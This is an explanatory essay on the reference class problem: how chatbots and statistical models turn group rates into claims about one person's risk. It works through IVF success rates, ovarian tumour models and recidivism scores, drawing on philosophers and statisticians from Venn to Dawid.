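# When language models turn population statistics into predictions about one person

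## From a group's rate to one person's chances

People ask chatbots for their own odds of surviving a cancer, having a baby after fertility treatment, winning a lawsuit or outliving their savings. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. For questions like these, the model has only statistics about groups. Researchers counted how often an outcome happened among many people, and the model turns their count into a statement about one person they never met.

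Take a woman who is thinking about in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a treatment in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and place an embryo in the womb. She types "I am 38, what are my chances?" Suppose, to have a figure to work with, that 25 of every 100 women aged 38 who began a treatment cycle had a baby from it. A reply of "about 25%" then rests on a short inference:

- A share r of group F has outcome G.
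- This person belongs to F.
- So the chance that this person will have G is r.

Philosophers call this a statistical syllogism, or a direct inference. The share in the first line is a relative frequency, the number of members of F who have the outcome divided by the number of members of F: r = |F∩G| / |F|. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (2019), treats the two premises as a reason for the conclusion, which is weaker than a proof. Unlike in an ordinary syllogism, true premises don't guarantee the conclusion here, because another pair of true premises can support a different number.

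Group F is the reference class, the group in which somebody measured the rate and with which the woman compares herself. The share r is the base rate. The probability in the last line is her individual risk, though it is disputed whether she has one. An earlier problem arises in the second line, because she may belong to several classes with different rates. She belongs to the class of women aged 38, but she may also belong to the classes of women who have already had a child, women with few eggs left, and patients at one particular clinic.

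### One person, many groups

In *The Logic of Chance* (third edition, 1888), the English logician John Venn observed that every individual has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He imagined a John Smith who is 30, lives in India and has cancer, and supposed that 98 in 100 men of 30 live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. All three proportions can be true together, yet each gives a different chance of survival when applied to Smith. Universal statements can't conflict in this way and all be true. If a man like Smith exists, it can't be true both that all men of 30 survive the year and that no cancer patients do.

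Venn distinguished a mild form of the problem from an aggravated one. In the mild form, one class contains the other, as men of 30 include men of 30 with cancer, and the wider class is a cruder guide than the narrower. In the aggravated form, the classes only partly overlap. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). An Englishman with consumption can't tell from these statistics whether to go, because they are consistent with nearly all consumptive English people dying there and with nearly all recovering. Venn noted that an insurance office could price his policy from the table for either group and come out right in the long run, provided that customers did not start choosing the table that suited them. The Englishman can't rely on a long-run average, because he is deciding only for himself.

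A constructed example shows how much uncertainty remains when only the two groups' rates are known. Groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and 10% of A and 30% of B have some outcome. One person belongs to both groups, along with 49 others, and nobody has data on those 50.

| If, among the 50 people in both groups | Cases among the other 950 in A | Cases among the other 950 in B | Rate in A | Rate in B |
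|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 50 have the outcome | 50 | 250 | 10% | 30% |
| none has the outcome | 100 | 300 | 10% | 30% |

Both rows reproduce the known rates exactly, so the rate among people like this one could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The data do not support an estimate of 20%, halfway between the two groups' rates. A larger overlap would narrow the range. If the groups shared 500 members, the rate among those 500 could not exceed 20%, because A has only 100 cases. But someone who knows only the two percentages does not know the size of the overlap.

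The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this difficulty the problem of the reference class in 1949. According to Thorn, Reichenbach thought that when two groups overlap, no formal rule could supply the rate among people who belong to both, and that the only course was to collect data on them. Thorn disagrees and offers the formula r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rates. If 60% of the residents on one side of a building own cars, and 40% of those on the third floor do, the formula gives a resident who belongs to both groups a 50% chance of owning one, which seems reasonable. For rates of 10% and 30%, however, it gives 4.5%, lower than either rate, because it treats 50% as neutral and so counts both groups as evidence against the outcome. Suppose instead that the outcome is a disease that affects 5% of the whole population, so that both groups have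 a higher risk than average. If membership in one group is also independent of membership in the other, among both the sick and the healthy, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability on new evidence) gives 47.5%. That calculation requires the population rate and an assumption about independence, neither of which can be worked out from the two group rates.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects rival theories of probability as well as frequentism, which defines a probability as the share of a class that has a given attribute. The classical theory divides the number of favourable cases by the number of equally possible ones, so someone must first decide what counts as a case. The propensity theory defines a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, which leaves open which features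 count as part of the set-up.

The subjective theory, which takes a probability to be a person's degree of belief, seems to offer the best way to avoid the problem, and a version that accepts any consistent set of beliefs does avoid it. But in Hájek's view, that version no longer explains why probability should guide anyone's decisions, since 5% and 60% would be equally acceptable answers for the woman of 38. A subjectivist who adds that beliefs ought to follow known frequencies must again decide which frequencies to use. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes the same objection to reading probabilities about single cases as credences, or degrees of belief, because calling them credences does not settle which facts ought to constrain the belief.

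Hájek splits the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of an event could be if it changes with every description of the event. Hájek answers that an event has no probability on its own, only a probability given some description. "25% given that she is 38" and "35% given that she has already had a child" can then both be true, just as someone can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. The epistemological problem is which of these conditional probabilities to rely on when making a decision. Hájek concedes that this problem remains, and it is the one a person consulting a chatbot faces. In *You are not an exception*, Clayton describes a man of 40 in Boston, without symptoms and fairly careful about social distancing, who wants to interpret a coronavirus test. He can't learn much from the result without knowing the infection rate in his population,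 but that population could be his neighbourhood, men of 40, people without symptoms, or all Americans.

### Being right on average and telling people apart

No single outcome can show whether a stated probability was correct. Reichenbach's 1938 book chapter *Probability and Induction* illustrates this with a die. The probability of not rolling a one is 5/6, but a single roll can't show whether it is 5/6 or 3/4. Any check therefore needs many predictions, and researchers check two different things.

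Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. According to *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, if a well-calibrated model gives patients a 30% chance of some event, 30% of them go on to have it. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines calibration more generally to mean that the predictions over a given set of cases should add up to the number of events that occur. Someone with calibrated predictions can therefore work out how many events to expect, but not which people will have them.

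The other is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to people who will have the outcome than to those who will not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, or AUC. As *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains, this is calculated by pairing each person who had the outcome with each person who did not, then finding the share of pairs in which the person who had the outcome was given the higher probability. By convention, a tie counts as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

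A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing people who will have the outcome from people who won't. Reichenbach imagined a class in which half the members have the outcome, and which is then split into two parts with rates of 1/4 and 3/4. If the class has 800 people, 400 in each part, a forecaster who quotes 50% to everyone predicts 400 cases, and 400 occur, so the calibration is perfect. But all 160,000 pairs of one person with the outcome and one without it are ties, so the c-statistic is 0.5. A second forecaster knows which part each person belongs to and quotes 25% or 75%. This forecaster also predicts 400 cases in total, and is right within each part too, but the c-statistic rises to 0.75. Reichenbach described the gain in terms of bets: someone who always bets on the likelier result wins half the time in the undivided class and three quarters of the time after the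 split.

A correct group rate does little to justify a personal estimate. If a model gives everyone the group's average, its estimates are perfectly calibrated over the whole group, but they don't help a person who wants to know whether her own chances are better or worse than average.

The opposite failure is a model that ranks patients correctly but gives risks too inaccurate to use. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* describes predicted risks of 7% for a high-risk patient and 1% for a low-risk patient where the observed risks are 70% and 10%. Systematic reviews have found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination, according to *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics*, so a published model with a high c-statistic may still give very inaccurate risks.

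Even a good figure leaves two kinds of uncertainty. Outcome uncertainty is what remains unpredictable about one person even when the rate is exactly right. With a true rate of 20%, 20 people in 100 have the outcome, but the rate doesn't identify which 20. Rate uncertainty is doubt about the 20% itself. If it comes from a study of 100 people, a standard 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%; with 10,000 people, it narrows to between 19% and 21%. Studying more people of the same sort reduces rate uncertainty but not outcome uncertainty. A rate can also be uncertain for reasons other than sample size. Höltgen points out that two mortality tables can give different figures for the same description of a person, so naming the reference class isn't enough to determine the number.

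Höltgen nonetheless thinks that the reference class problem is not really a problem. Different methods of prediction are calibrated on different sets of cases, and one can pick a method expected to be calibrated on the set one cares about. That seems right for an insurer or a hospital. But it mostly leaves the woman of 38 with a different question, which is what set of cases she cares about, and that set may contain only her own case. Höltgen partly concedes this, saying that for a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, we can't hope for calibration over such a small set. Good calibration in the past still gives some reason to trust the next prediction.

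### When a language model draws the inference

A chatbot's reply usually leaves out the reference class, which an actuary's table prints at the head of the column. Reichenbach complained that ordinary language suppresses the class and speaks of a single event, and chatbots write in ordinary language. The model may recall the figure from its training text, estimate it without any particular source, look it up during the conversation or calculate it with a formula, but "your chances are about 25%" reads the same in all four cases. By saying "your", the chatbot also gives the syllogism's conclusion without its two premises, so the user has no way to object that she is not in group F.

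Early measurements suggest that such figures can go wrong in the way the high-risk and low-risk patients illustrate. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) elicited risk scores for individuals from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and from a version of Meta's Llama. The scores often ranked people well, but the stated probabilities typically differed from observed frequencies by about 24 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 17 for Llama. This error matters to a user who asks for her chances, because she is asking for the absolute number. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so these results are not a guide to the size of the gap in newer ones.

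A chatbot may also have information about the person that no printed table could contain. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored the safety of replies in real conversations from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, first in isolation and then against the health facts that the same user had disclosed in earlier chats. The second scoring covered 5,657 conversations from 427 users. Conversations from users aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely as those from 18-to-25-year-olds to move into the high-risk band when the scoring included this history. The study looked at advice rather than quoted odds, but odds depend on the same sort of facts, and a chatbot can prompt the user for any that are missing.

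Answering the 38-year-old woman therefore takes several steps, and the question of whether she has a risk of her own to discover underlies all of them. The model should first choose the group, then ask her for the facts that would change that choice. After that it can produce a figure, check that it transfers to her from the people researchers counted, and adjust it for what sets her apart. Where outcomes vary widely, the spread may serve her better than an average. The model then has to state the odds in numbers and words, and say how the rate may not fit her and whether it is likely to be too high or too low. Testing whether a model can do all this reliably requires many people whose outcomes have been recorded.

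## Whether one person has a risk of their own

Under Hájek's answer, both 25% and 35% can be correct chances for the woman of 38, each under a different description of her. But if she has a risk of her own, as she has a height, at most one of them is right, and better data might show which. When a chatbot tells her "your chance is 25%", the statement seems to imply that she has such a risk, although the figure comes from data about other people.

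### No risk apart from a description

Stern (2012), a cardiologist, denies that patients have individual risks. In Stern's view, every risk in medicine is conditional on the risk factors a model includes, and the figure for the same patient can change substantially when those factors change. Stern's best evidence is that established models give different estimates for the same people, as a scatterplot in the paper shows for two models of hospital mortality, APACHE II and MPM II. Stern argues that adding factors would not bring such models together on a patient's true risk, because a longer list only picks out another group.

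Stern makes one exception, for Mendelian inheritance. If both parents carry one copy of the gene variant that causes cystic fibrosis, each child has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting two copies. That figure follows from how genes pass from parent to child, so calculating it doesn't require choosing a group of people and counting cases.

Stern's practical advice is less convincing. Stern recommends relying on clinically important subgroups, for example by treating high blood pressure mainly according to the patient's blood pressure and not a calculated risk. This may be sensible, but it still requires choosing a group, because people with a given blood pressure are also a reference class, and usually a broader one than the model's.

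A patient might still have a risk of her own that nobody can measure. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, show why it can't be determined from the usual data, which record one outcome per person. They imagine two large populations of violent offenders in which 60% reoffend. In the first, every offender has a 60% risk. In the second, 60% of offenders are certain to reoffend and the other 40% are certain not to. In both populations, a random sample of two offenders contains two reoffenders with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, one with probability 48% and none with probability 16%. Larger samples don't distinguish the populations either.

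Repeated outcomes can distinguish a population in which each offender might or might not reoffend from one in which each is either certain to reoffend or certain not to. If researchers followed ten offenders from each population through five comparable periods, those from the second would behave the same way every time, while most of those from the first would show mixed results. Imrey and Dawid therefore think it realistic to estimate individual risks of migraines or epileptic seizures, because the patient's own history supplies the data. A patient has no such history for five-year cancer survival, which happens once or not at all. IVF falls between these cases, since a woman may have several cycles, but she is older at each one and may stop after a success.

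### A margin of error for one person

In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke tried to calculate the uncertainty about a single person, and made a mistake that is easy to repeat. They examined questionnaires and scoring systems that estimate whether a violent offender will offend again. One of these, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories by score. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people had reoffended, or 35%. To find the margin of error, they used a standard formula for the 95% confidence interval of a proportion, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

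(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of people observed, and z is 1.96. With n = 116, the interval runs from 27% to 44%. Hart and colleagues then set n to 1, got an interval from 3% to 91%, and presented it as the margin of error for an individual. They concluded that the test results were "virtually meaningless" at the individual level.

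Imrey and Dawid reject the calculation on several grounds. In the formula, n is the number of people whose outcomes produced the 35%, and one person's outcome can only produce 0% or 100%. The formula also fails for a real sample of one. If the true rate is 20%, the supposed 95% interval contains it only 80% of the time. Most importantly, changing n doesn't change what the interval estimates. The outcomes of 116 offenders are evidence about the rate in their category, and a smaller sample is weaker evidence about the same rate. To calculate an interval for one offender's own risk, Hart and colleagues would have needed outcomes from that offender, or data or assumptions about how risks vary within the category, and they had none of these.

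Their own illustration shows the error in their method. A player draws from an ordinary pack of cards and wins unless the card is a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. For a single deal, their method gives an interval from 12% to 99%, but nobody doubts the 75%, because it follows from the make-up of the pack. Dawid (2018) points out in *On Individual Risk* that the success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%, which no confidence interval usefully describes. The method treats uncertainty about the outcome, which is considerable here, as uncertainty about the rate, which is zero. A chatbot would make the same error if it told an offender "35%, but for you it could be anything from 3% to 91%". It could correctly give a range of 27% to 44% for the offender's category, and add that even an exact rate would not settle what this offender will do.

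Assigning someone to the wrong category is one kind of error that does concern the individual. *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* (Harris, Rice and Quinsey, 2008) puts the probability that a score on the Guide is off by more than one category at below 5%. A chatbot can make a similar error when a user misremembers a test result.

### A property of the patient or a degree of belief

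Doctors say that statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, reduce a patient's risk of a heart attack. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, argues that in saying this they treat the risk as a propensity, a physical tendency in the patient. The drug acts on the patient's body, not on the doctor's opinion, so whatever it reduces would have to be in the body too.

Fuller doubts that a study can supply one patient's propensity to have a heart attack. Heart attacks may result from mechanisms that leave nothing to chance. If so, each patient's propensity is 0% or 100%, and no patient's is 3%. If propensities lie in between, they may vary so much that the average fits few patients. Either way, studies don't measure them directly. A doctor who quotes 3% is like someone who has drawn a ball from an urn without looking and judges its likely colour from the mix of balls in the urn. The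 doctor hasn't found the figure by examining the patient, the way someone can work out the odds of a die by examining its faces and weight.

Fuller therefore reads the 3% as a rational credence, the degree of belief a doctor should have if the study is the only evidence. Taking the statin is then like drawing from a second urn, in which 2 balls in 100 stand for heart attacks instead of 3, though that average leaves open what the drug does for any one patient. This view is attractive because a credence can be right without matching anything inside the patient. The credence covers both real chance and the doctor's ignorance of how this patient differs from others, and nobody has to separate the two. In both of Imrey and Dawid's populations, for instance, 60% is the right credence about an offender picked at random.

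Devanesan (2023) replied in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, accepting that 3% is the right credence for a doctor who knows only that the patient belongs to the group. But the patient may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and a rational credence has to account for all those groups, which brings back the reference class problem. Devanesan also describes a patient who takes two drugs that researchers have only studied separately. The drugs' effects might add up or cancel out, or the combination might be harmful. Devanesan holds that no credence would be rational without evidence about how the drugs interact.

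That last claim goes too far, because the patient taking both drugs still has to decide what to do, and Devanesan accepts that anyone who acts needs a credence. The rest of the objection stands, because Fuller explains what kind of thing the 3% is but not why it should be 3% when another group's rate is 6%.

### From the group to the person and back

Dawid sorts theories of probability by whether they start from groups or from individuals. In a "groupist" theory, a probability is a frequency in a collection of cases, while in an "individualist" theory it applies to a single event, for example as the odds at which someone would bet on it. Both kinds of theory need an account of how their probabilities relate to those of the other kind.

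A frequentist may apply a group's rate to one member only if all the members are identical in every relevant respect, which people never are. Someone who thinks in terms of betting odds needs a weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that swapping the members around would not change the odds they would accept. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that anyone who regards an endless series of cases as exchangeable must expect the share with the outcome to settle at some limit. If they then learned only that limit, they would have to use it as the probability for each case. The group's rate is therefore the right figure for every member, as long as the person using it can't tell the members apart.

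Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. For someone who knows nothing about the students, the failure rate in statistics is a reasonable estimate of Karl's risk of failing, until they learn that he is especially bright. Karl's failure rate in his other exams is an equally defensible starting point, and it will usually be a different number. Dawid sees no clear reason why the estimate should settle on a final value, which he calls "deep" risk, as more facts about Karl are added. He also sees little prospect of checking whether it does, because each added fact shrinks the group of matching people until only Karl is left.

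Dawid's other approach starts with a probability for each individual, from any source, and checks it against observed frequencies. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, but not on the odd-numbered days, when it either always rains or never does. A stricter test requires calibration on every subset of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their forecasts must converge as the series goes on, and in that sense each case has a correct probability.

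This is as close as Dawid comes to finding individual risks, and it has serious limits. The correct values depend on the information used, so they differ for a forecaster who knows more. No general method is guaranteed to find them. Because the result concerns an endless series, a forecaster could change the figure for any one person to almost anything and still pass the test. A perfect record on other women would therefore not prove that the figure for the woman of 38 was right.

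Dawid treats a probability for one person as a judgement, to be trusted if the forecaster has a good record on many people. Dawid says it makes no sense to score such forecasts by how close they are to objective individual risks, because "there are no such things". A forecaster who uses more detail can in principle say something more specific about the person, but has more trouble showing that the forecasts are sound. This is a problem for a chatbot given a user's whole history, because few other people share that history and there may be almost no outcomes to check its figure against.

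### What everyone in the group shares

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose drew a related distinction in 1985 between the causes of cases, which explain why one member of a population falls ill and another doesn't, and the causes of incidence, which explain why the population has a high or low rate of illness. Rose observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause most of the cases, but it would not distinguish the people who fell ill from those who didn't.

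Lists of risk factors mostly come from comparisons within a population, so they can omit a factor that everyone there shared. Suppose that in one country a disease affects 2% of people without a certain gene variant and 4% of people with it. In a second country, where everybody breathes dirtier air, the figures are 6% and 12%. The variant doubles the risk in both countries, and a study in either would identify it. But if a model uses the first country's rates and considers only the variant, its estimates for people in the second country will be a third of the correct figure, even though they match the people in the first country's study on every factor the model considers.

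### One patient, 59,400 estimates

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much choices of this kind can change the figure for an actual patient. Like Stern, they hold that truly individual risks do not exist. Their example was the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors use this estimate to help decide whether to refer a patient for specialised cancer surgery, commonly with a threshold of 10%.

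The team set aside 100 patients who had had surgery at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, and applied every model to them. Every model used the same six facts, including the patient's age, the size of the tumour and the blood level of CA125, a protein often raised in ovarian cancer. The team varied how they built the models (33 ways), how they defined measurements and handled missing data (6 ways), and whether the training patients came from Leuven, Malmö or Rome, which gave 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 scenarios. They ran each scenario on 100 random samples of training patients, producing 59,400 models for each of three sample sizes (400, 2,000 and 10,000). The larger samples required synthetic patients, generated by a program to resemble the real ones. With samples of 400, real and synthetic patients gave the same average spread in predictions.

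The table gives that spread as a 95% range, which is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of one patient's estimates, averaged over the 100 patients. It also gives the average share of models whose estimates fell on the opposite side of the 10% threshold from the majority.

| Training patients | 95% range, only the sample varies | 95% range, everything varies | Models against the majority, only the sample varies | Models against the majority, everything varies |
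|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, the choice of sample hardly mattered, but the other choices still moved an average patient's estimate across a range of 39 percentage points. For one patient, the range covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 100%. An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the variation from the choice of sample. The AUC, the usual measure of discrimination, didn't reveal the rest either. Its average was between 0.92 and 0.93 at every sample size, whether or not the other choices varied.

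Some of the 39 points come from poor modelling. One option was to split each continuous measurement at its median, which discards information, and the AUCs of individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. A careful team would have ruled some of these models out. But every model used the same six facts, so the study leaves out the disagreement Stern emphasises, between models that use different facts. The share of malignant tumours also differed between hospitals, at 23% in the Malmö data and 50% in the Rome data. When only the hospital changed, estimates from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, still varied by 11 points on average for patients with the same six facts. Rose's distinction suggests that this was partly because the hospitals' patients differed in ways the six facts don't record.

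### Asking only once

Barreñada and colleagues argue that better results across a population are enough to justify still basing decisions on such a model, even if an equally useful model would lead to different decisions for some of the same patients. A hospital can accept this because it treats many patients and benefits from the overall improvement, but a woman with one tumour gets only one decision.

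In *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, an early reply to Hart and colleagues, Mossman and Sellke (2007) argue that well-founded probabilities help with single decisions too. If all anyone knows about a person is her category, unknown differences within that category shouldn't affect a rational choice, so the policy that works best on average for the category is also the best bet for each person in it. When the decision threshold lies outside the confidence interval for the category's rate, knowing the exact rate would almost certainly not change the decision. If it lies inside the interval, it is still sensible to decide by whether the estimate is above or below the threshold.

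The ovarian results partly support this, because the models agreed more about whether to refer a patient than about her exact risk. On average, 89% of the models put a patient on the same side of the 10% threshold for referral. If a patient's estimates ranged from 30% to 69%, for example, every model in that range would lead to a referral. She could therefore rely on the referral decision much more than on any one estimate of her chance of cancer. For a few patients, the models split almost evenly, so the referral would depend on which model the hospital used.

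The argument also requires evidence that the model improves decisions, and good average accuracy isn't enough. The study measured improvement with relative utility, where 1 means perfect decisions and 0 or less means decisions no better than treating every patient alike. With 10,000 training patients and all the choices varying, the median was 0.18 and the worst model scored −1.5. The same argument supports a chatbot's figure only if somebody has tested decisions based on figures like it.

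Many people who ask for their odds have no fixed threshold in mind. They want to decide how much to save, what to tell their family or whether to try again, and their decision may be different at 15% than at 40%. Defending a model by its benefit to the population does little for them because, even on that defence, an equally useful model might have given them the other figure.

### What a model may say

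In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie explained her decision to have a preventive double mastectomy by writing that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the figure came from the website of a genetic-testing company, which said that people with a mutation in either of two genes had risks of "up to 87%" by age 70. Her sentence omitted "up to" and the age limit, and turned a statement about a group into one about her. Jolie did add that the risk is different for each woman.

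The positions in this debate allow a model to say different things. In the table, the 38-year-old woman has asked about her chances, and the known rate for her age is 25%.

| Position | What a model could tell her |
|---|---|
| Risk is a physical tendency in the person | "Your chance is 25%." |
| Stern | "Of 100 women aged 38 who began a cycle, 25 had a baby." |
| Fuller | "Going only by your age, 25% is a reasonable expectation." |
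| Devanesan | The same, with an account of the other groups she belongs to and how the figure allows for them |
| Dawid | "My forecast for you is 25%. When I have said 25% in the past, about a quarter of the women had a baby." |
| Barreñada and colleagues | "This model gives 25% for women with your answers. Another good model might give a very different figure." |

A chatbot can justify Dawid's sentence only with a record that someone has checked. Almost everyone in the debate would accept "Of 100 people like you, 25 had a baby," provided the chatbot specifies how those people were like her. Otherwise, "like you" leaves the reference class unstated, just as "your chance" does.

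Imrey and Dawid object to phrases such as "her risk" because they make the figure sound like something the person has, when it came from the outcomes of a reference group. They call such a figure "individualized" because it is the rate among people who match her on chosen characteristics, and they reserve "individual" for a risk that would be hers alone. The distinction matters when sources give different figures. If a woman has been told "your chance is 25%" and a second source says 35%, she can only conclude that somebody is wrong. If the first figure was instead presented as the rate among 100 women aged 38, she can ask which women the second figure describes.

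When something happens to a person repeatedly, a model can sometimes give that person's own rate. If a user had migraines in 12 of the last 50 weeks, her own rate is 24% of weeks, though it applies to next week only if her condition is stable.

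## Choosing the group to compare the person with: fertility and IVF odds

When a chatbot tells the 38-year-old woman that "of 100 women aged 38 who began a cycle, 25 had a baby," it has chosen one of the many groups she belongs to. Philosophers have proposed rules for this choice, and statisticians can sometimes avoid it by combining groups. The choice matters a lot in fertility medicine, where registries publish several success rates for the same patients.

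### Rules for picking one group

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. By that rule, women of 38 are a better comparison for her than women in general, but the rule has no threshold for reliability. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 people in a broad group have some outcome. The rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 21%. A narrower group within it contains 12 people who are more like the person asking, and 5 of them have the outcome. Their rate is 42%, with an interval from about 15% to 72%. Reichenbach's rule gives 42% if 12 people are enough for reliable statistics, and 20% if they aren't.

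The rule also fails when two groups overlap and neither contains the other. HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), a statistical report from the UK's fertility regulator, gives birth rates for patients aged 18 to 37 by ethnicity and by type of family. The rate per embryo transferred was 30% for Black patients and 42% for patients in female same-sex couples. A 33-year-old Black woman with a female partner belongs to both groups, but the report gives no rate for women in both. The regulator's data also don't show what causes the ethnic difference, so she can't tell whether those causes apply to her.

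Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate the same difficulty with the philosopher Renée Bolinger's version of a puzzle about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten former boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout, so his chance of having paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the group he is compared with. But the counts show that he paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer was both, and only Alfred is both. The three percentages alone don't show this, so a chatbot has reason to look at the counts behind conflicting rates before choosing between them.

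The American philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using a homogeneous class, one that no further fact would divide into parts with different rates. F is homogeneous for outcome G if P(G | F and C) = P(G | F) for every further attribute C, so learning more about a person in F doesn't change the prediction. Roth and Tolbert object that nobody can find or verify such a class with finite data, because the condition covers every possible way of dividing it. Even the group of 12 can be divided into the 5 who have the outcome and the 7 who don't, with rates of 100% and 0%. Salmon ruled out divisions that use the outcome itself, but an irrelevant fact such as month of birth can produce nearly the same division by chance. Testing every relevant combination of facts is also infeasible. Twenty yes-or-no facts make 1,048,576 combinations, more than twice the 449,772 IVF cycles that US clinics reported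 for 2024, according to ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026).

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg gave each class an interval instead of a single rate. Under his rules, two classes conflict only if neither interval lies inside the other. If they conflict and one class is part of the other, the estimate comes from the narrower class. If they don't conflict, it comes from the class with the more precise interval. The interval for the 12 people contains the one for the 10,000, so the estimate is 19% to 21%.

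That is a cautious response to sparse data, but a little more data can change the answer abruptly. If the narrow group had 24 members and 10 had the outcome, its rate would still be 42%, but its interval would run from 22% to 63%. The classes would then conflict, and the answer would jump from about 20% to that interval. When conflicting classes overlap but neither contains the other, Kyburg's later work with Choh Man Teng uses an interval that covers the intervals of both. Even if both British rates were exact, this would give the woman of 33 a range of 30% to 42%, and the rate among women in both groups could still lie outside it.

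### Using both groups at once

Partial pooling combines the two rates instead of choosing one. It treats the broad group's rate as if it were the record of a certain number of people, then adds the people in the narrow group. If the broad rate p₀ counts as m people, and k of the n people in the narrow group have the outcome, the estimate is:

(k + m × p₀) / (n + m)

If we give the broad group's 20% rate the weight of 30 people, it counts as 6 cases in 30. Adding the narrow group's 5 cases in 12 gives 11 in 42, or about 26%, with a 95% interval from roughly 14% to 40%. As the narrow group grows, the estimate moves gradually towards that group's own rate.

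The value of m is still a judgement about how far the true rates of subgroups like this one tend to lie from the broad rate. In the standard version of the method, the standard deviation of those rates is √(p₀(1 − p₀)/(m + 1)), so counting the broad rate as 30 people assumes a typical difference of about 7 percentage points. An analyst with data on many subgroups can estimate this variation, but someone with data on only one has to guess.

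| The broad rate of 20% counts as | Typical difference between subgroups and the broad rate | Estimate from 5 cases in 12 | Estimate from 50 cases in 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 12 points | 32% | 40% |
| 30 people | 7 points | 26% | 37% |
| 100 people | 4 points | 22% | 32% |

Pooling also assumes there is no known reason for the subgroup to be exceptional. A woman who has had both fallopian tubes removed has almost no chance of conceiving without IVF. Averaging her with other women her age would give the wrong answer for any reasonable value of m.

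Roth and Tolbert argue that a statistical model doesn't remove the need to choose a group, even though it combines information from many overlapping ones. Training a model amounts to grouping people automatically, and equally accurate models can group the same person differently, as the ovarian-tumour models did. They also argue that such disagreements are easier to resolve when the models make predictions about many people. Suppose that one model predicts an average risk of 20% for 1,000 patients and another predicts 40% for the same patients. Those patients form a reference class. If 390 of them have the outcome, the first model is clearly wrong about that class, and its developers can correct it. If 300 do, both models need correcting. Repeating this process removes large disagreements that affect many people, provided that somebody records the outcomes. Roth and Tolbert accept that it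 can't resolve a disagreement about one woman.

In *Personalized Prediction by Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution*, Huang and Juba (2025) use an algorithm to choose a new group for each person. It looks for a group that contains the person and in which a very simple rule, using about two facts, predicts the outcome well. On several medical datasets, this was generally more accurate than one simple rule for everybody and about as accurate as standard methods that are harder to interpret. Such a search normally needs a minimum group size, because otherwise it can choose a group containing only that person, which has no statistical meaning. The designer who sets the minimum decides how many people make a rate reliable, which Reichenbach left open. The algorithm predicts yes or no, so it wouldn't give the 38-year-old woman her odds.

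### The same births, divided by different numbers

An IVF success rate also depends on which stage of treatment it is counted from. *How to Interpret ART Success Rates*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, distinguishes three stages. An intended retrieval begins when a woman starts fertility drugs or monitoring with a plan to collect eggs. It becomes an actual retrieval if doctors collect at least one egg, and a transfer follows if there is an embryo to place in the womb. Some cycles stop before retrieval or before transfer.

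The table shows live-birth rates from CDC's *2021 National ART Summary* for US patients using their own eggs. Despite the title, these figures cover egg retrievals begun in 2020 and embryo transfers begun within the following 12 months.

| Share with a live birth | Under 35 | 35–37 | 38–40 | Over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per intended retrieval | 50.7% | 36.3% | 23.3% | 7.9% |
| Per actual retrieval | 53.7% | 39.7% | 26.4% | 9.4% |
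| Per transfer | 49.1% | 44.8% | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Per new patient, after all her intended retrievals | 61.5% | 49.5% | 35.2% | 13.2% |

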